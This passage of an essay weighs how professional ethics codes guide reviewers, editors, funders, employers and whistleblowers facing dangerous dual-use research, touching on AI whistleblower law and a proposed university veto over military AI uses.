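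The codes are harder to reconcile when a researcher is worried about a colleague's work. The AAUP's *Statement on Professional Ethics* (1966) asks professors to "respect and defend the free inquiry of associates", even when they disagree with the results, but UNESCO makes researchers responsible for reporting concerns about dual-use projects. A virologist who reports a colleague's experiment to the university's biosafety committee follows UNESCO's rule and may seem to break the AAUP's. Reporting a physical danger doesn't break the AAUP's rule, because she isn't attacking his conclusions, but she would break it if she raised a safety concern because his results threatened her own theory.

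### Colleagues and campaigners

A scientist may criticise a colleague's experiment in print, decline to help with it and urge the colleague to stop. UNESCO wants governments to ensure that researchers can receive criticism from colleagues around the world "without hindrance". The critic may not harass the colleague, and should disclose it if they compete for grants.

Suppose a scientist who thinks a colleague's research is dangerous sits on the committee that decides whether he gets tenure. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) expects her to be objective, so she must not call his work mediocre because she thinks it is dangerous. If he has repeatedly broken safety rules, she can raise that openly, since it concerns his conduct. But if the university approved his experiments and he did them carefully, voting against him over the danger would punish him for doing what it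 allowed. She should instead ask the biosafety committee to reconsider its approval.

The AAUP also holds that a university may not dismiss her for an opinion she expresses as a citizen unless the opinion clearly demonstrates that she is unfit for her post. The association thinks such opinions rarely do.

Campaigners have the most freedom because they usually have no direct power over a laboratory. They may call for a ban, lobby legislators and ask funders to withdraw. They should disclose who pays them and be honest about their evidence, and they may not threaten or harass researchers. Wain-Hobson has written weekly essays for Biosafety Now since January 2024, and wants the NIH to make every grant holder promise not to "draw blood". His readers can easily see which side he is on. But he writes that the people who ignored IAP's statement don't care, are serving themselves or are incompetent.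 He is free to write this, although some of them may have judged the risks differently.

The same person can campaign against a kind of research and edit a journal that might publish it. Thomas Inglesby signed the journal editors' statement of 2003 as the editor of a biosecurity journal, and in 2014 he and Marc Lipsitch supported a halt to funding for experiments like the ferret studies. An editor with such a record can keep his opinion, but if a paper on one of these experiments reached his journal, he should tell its authors about his public position and let another editor make the final decision.

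### A reviewer who thinks a sound paper is dangerous

Suppose a journal asks a virologist to review a paper that identifies mutations that let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. She finds no mistakes in it, but she thinks publishing the method could help someone start a pandemic.

The reviewer could recommend rejection by falsely claiming that the samples were too small and the controls inadequate. This would violate the AAUP's standard of objectivity, and it probably wouldn't work. The authors could add the animals she asked for, which would make the method more reliable for anyone who wanted to misuse it. They could also submit the paper elsewhere. If each journal has an independent 30% chance of choosing a reviewer who gets the paper rejected this way, and would otherwise accept it, authors who try up to four journals have about a 99% chance of publishing. The false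 objections also would not have alerted anyone who could assess the danger.

She can instead tell the editor that the paper is technically sound but that she considers it dangerous. She should identify the passages that worry her and ask for a security review by people with the right expertise. She should also disclose anything that might bias her, such as a competing paper or membership of a campaign group. This is consistent with IAP's principle that scientists who evaluate publications should promote responsible conduct among the people they evaluate. If she is wrong about the danger, the other experts or the authors can explain why, which they couldn't do if she had disguised her objection as a complaint about sample sizes.

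An open referral might not stop publication, since the authors can submit the paper to another journal. But they will know what worried her, and may agree to leave something out, as the discoverers of the new botulinum toxin did.

Lying to prevent a pandemic would probably achieve only a delay in this case, and it would do harm beyond this one paper. If authors come to believe that reviewers invent flaws, they will take real criticism less seriously, including criticism of their safety measures.

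It is harder to say what the reviewer should do if the editor ignores her concerns. She shouldn't give the manuscript to a newspaper, because she received it in confidence and the newspaper might spread the method. She could appeal to the publisher or ask the editor to pass her concerns to the authors' institution. If the paper contained an easy recipe for killing millions, she would be justified in breaking confidence to warn the government. This would be a serious step, but she could defend it in public afterwards, and she would not have deceived the people who had to make the decision.

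### Editors

In January 2003, editors, scientists and government officials met in Washington, a day after a workshop on publishing and bioterrorism. In the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), 32 people, including the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and that the paper should then "be modified, or not be published".

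The group also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the results. These two commitments conflict when the dangerous part of a paper is the detail others need to repeat the experiment. The group gave no rule for choosing between them and admitted that it couldn't define dangerous information with a list. An editor can sometimes avoid the conflict by leaving the details out of the paper and sharing them with approved researchers, but the H5N1 dispute showed that this is hard to arrange.

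The Journal Editors and Authors Group committed its members to developing methods for reviewing papers that raise security issues, and to telling authors and readers about those methods. An editor who rejects a sound paper as too dangerous should therefore tell its authors so. She may not leave the paper unanswered for a year, hoping they will give up, or claim that it didn't interest her readers.

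The statement's signatories left publication decisions to editors. Donald Kennedy of *Science*, a signatory, didn't contradict it when he said he would have published the 1918 influenza paper whatever the government's biosecurity board advised. The statement therefore protects editors from officials at least as much as it protects the public from dangerous papers.

### Funders, employers and officials

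A funder may refuse to pay for a whole line of research. UNESCO gives funders and employers the same rights as researchers, provided they don't use those rights to impede researchers' rights. It asks them to specify any cases where they need to depart from its recommended rights and responsibilities "as explicitly and narrowly as possible". A funder that thinks some experiments could cause a catastrophe should therefore publish its criteria before scientists apply, and disclose any stake it has in the decision. The NIH fell short of this when it halted a pathogen centre's work in 2025 without explaining the risks. A funder also shouldn't cancel an unrelated grant because a scientist publicly defends the disputed research.

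Employers control the laboratory, so they can refuse space for an experiment or stop one they consider unsafe. UNESCO expects managers to act when their researchers warn of new hazards. Employers should disclose any financial interest, such as income from licensing the results.

Employers may restrict publication too, but UNESCO says such restrictions should be kept to a minimum and written into the terms of employment, with a clear way to appeal. Those terms may not cover an unexpected danger. A contract drafted for the mousepox project, for example, might not have mentioned vaccine resistance. An employer could prepare for this with a clause that allows a short delay while someone independent examines a hazardous result.

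The American Association of University Professors says that before a university dismisses a professor for misconduct, it should give her written charges and a hearing, with an adviser and a full record. In the meantime, the university may suspend her only if her presence threatens immediate harm, and must normally keep paying her. These procedures would be too slow for dealing with a dangerous virus, but the university can lock the freezer that holds the virus without dismissing anyone.

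Officials may use any powers the law gives them, and should give their reasons and disclose their interests. They should not use private influence to get a result they have no power to order. If a government scientist calls an editor and suggests that she drop a paper, she may wonder what will happen to her journal or her own grants if she refuses. Rachel Levinson of the White House science office and Elizabeth George of the National Nuclear Security Administration behaved better at the 2003 meeting. They signed the statement by name, so authors could see that the government had helped to shape it.

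### Refusing to take part and reporting a danger

People low in a laboratory's hierarchy are often the first to see a problem and have the most to lose by mentioning it. Under a UNESCO recommendation, researchers have the right to withdraw on grounds of conscience from a project that is dual-use or that undermines human welfare, dignity or rights. They also have a right and a responsibility to report their concerns, and employers should protect them from retribution. The recommendation also covers technicians and students.

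This right is much broader than IAP's duty to refuse research that can only do harm. A technician may leave an influenza project that she thinks is too risky, even if her supervisor reasonably disagrees and has no duty to stop. She still has to leave responsibly, because walking out while infected ferrets need care might create the danger she fears. The AAUP asks professors who are considering leaving to take into account the effect on their institution and give due notice, and similar advice would suit her.

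The main weakness of UNESCO's protection is that it is only a recommendation to governments, so a researcher can't sue her employer for violating it. LSE's *The UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers will transform working conditions* (2020) explains that countries are supposed to be checked every four years, but that full implementation will take a long time in many of them. IAP adds a duty to raise concerns about activities that violate the Biological Weapons Convention or customary international law, but this doesn't cover an experiment that is reckless but lawful.

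Some AI employees have stronger protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against certain employees who report, with reasonable cause, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

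But this law protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same danger has to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press or signs a public appeal such as *Pacing the Frontier*. The EU's whistleblower directive was to cover reports of AI Act violations from 2 August 2026, but it may not protect people who report a danger the Act doesn't address.

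A public warning may reveal a dangerous method, which is a good reason to protect reports to authorities more strongly than public disclosures. This reason is weak when the warning contains no hazardous details or the authorities have already ignored it.

### A veto over military use

A right to withdraw from a project protects one person's conscience, but her employer can replace her and continue the work. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that institutions should be able to veto military uses of AI research. They say ethics statements fail because everyone in a long chain of decisions can blame someone else, and because universities that refuse military money lose out to those that accept it. Institutions can also treat the paperwork as a substitute for changing what they do.

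One version of the plan would set up a university committee of three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. If five of the eight agreed within 30 days, they could block the transfer of research for purposes such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, or mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. The committee would publish its reasons, researchers could appeal to a separate board, and every veto would be reviewed after a year. Staff who used the veto would be protected from retaliation. Its fixed triggers, appeals and yearly review make this plan procedurally better than the draft treaty on superintelligence.

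Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a simple model, which assumes that a veto would work. Let *n* be the number of organisations in the chain and *a* the chance that each additional one cooperates. The enforceable share of responsibility is then *a*^(*n*−1)/*n*, or about 13% with six organisations and *a* = 0.95. With the default numbers, competition also leads institutions to settle at 15% of full restraint. The model multiplies the two figures, so even perfect ethics paperwork prevents only about 2% of the harm. With a veto, the model sets enforceability at 100% and restraint at whatever level the committee requires.

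They have better evidence from the review boards that protect human subjects, which can stop a study. But they acknowledge that these boards have no authority over harm to outsiders or over how people use published results. A military veto would have to control both the harm and the uses.

The proposal is also unclear about publication. Sahoo and colleagues insist the veto would cover only transfer and deployment, leaving inquiry and publication free. Yet one of their sample grant conditions requires the committee to review research before publication, and they describe publication as a point at which someone could have restricted facial recognition. A committee that can only refuse licences respects the AAUP's "full freedom", but an army can still read the paper and build its own version. Letting the committee hold back papers too would make the veto more effective but would conflict directly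 with that freedom.

Sahoo and colleagues admit that a government could take control of the committees and use them to suppress research into its own wrongdoing. They exaggerate when they reply that the alternative is no governance, since violators of the export controls they describe can already be imprisoned for up to 20 years. A university could reasonably try the narrower version, limited to licences and partnerships. It should also let researchers who think defence work is right do it elsewhere without losing their posts.

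### Ethics rules for security research

USENIX Security, a leading conference on computer security, required everyone submitting a paper for 2026 either to analyse whom the research might affect or to justify another approach. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* to help researchers comply. They accept that security research can do real harm, and mention the retracted paper on "hypocritical commits", which led to a dispute over consent and the deception of software developers. But they warn that ethics rules must not discourage research into attacks, because spies and criminals plan theirs without ethics review.

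Some of these researchers have themselves developed a tool that finds flaws in the software connecting devices such as sensors to a network. The software's maintainers can use it to find and fix the flaws, but an attacker could use it to look for flaws in other products. If researchers abandoned such tools for fear of a hostile reviewer, the flaws would still exist, and an attacker might find them first.

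Davis and colleagues give no evidence that the new rule had deterred anyone, and they have an interest in the matter because they must follow it. Their warning is still plausible, given how scientists in Kempner's studies reacted to political pressure. They ask reviewers to consider harm to real people rather than "overblown hypothetical" harm. This is good advice for most software flaws, which someone can fix after a researcher reports them, but it would be bad advice for a paper on a pandemic virus, because the harm remains hypothetical until the outbreak starts. A reviewer of security research could ask who could fix the flaw and how long it would take. If nobody could fix it before an attacker caused a disaster, she should ask the editor for the same kind of security review as the virologist.
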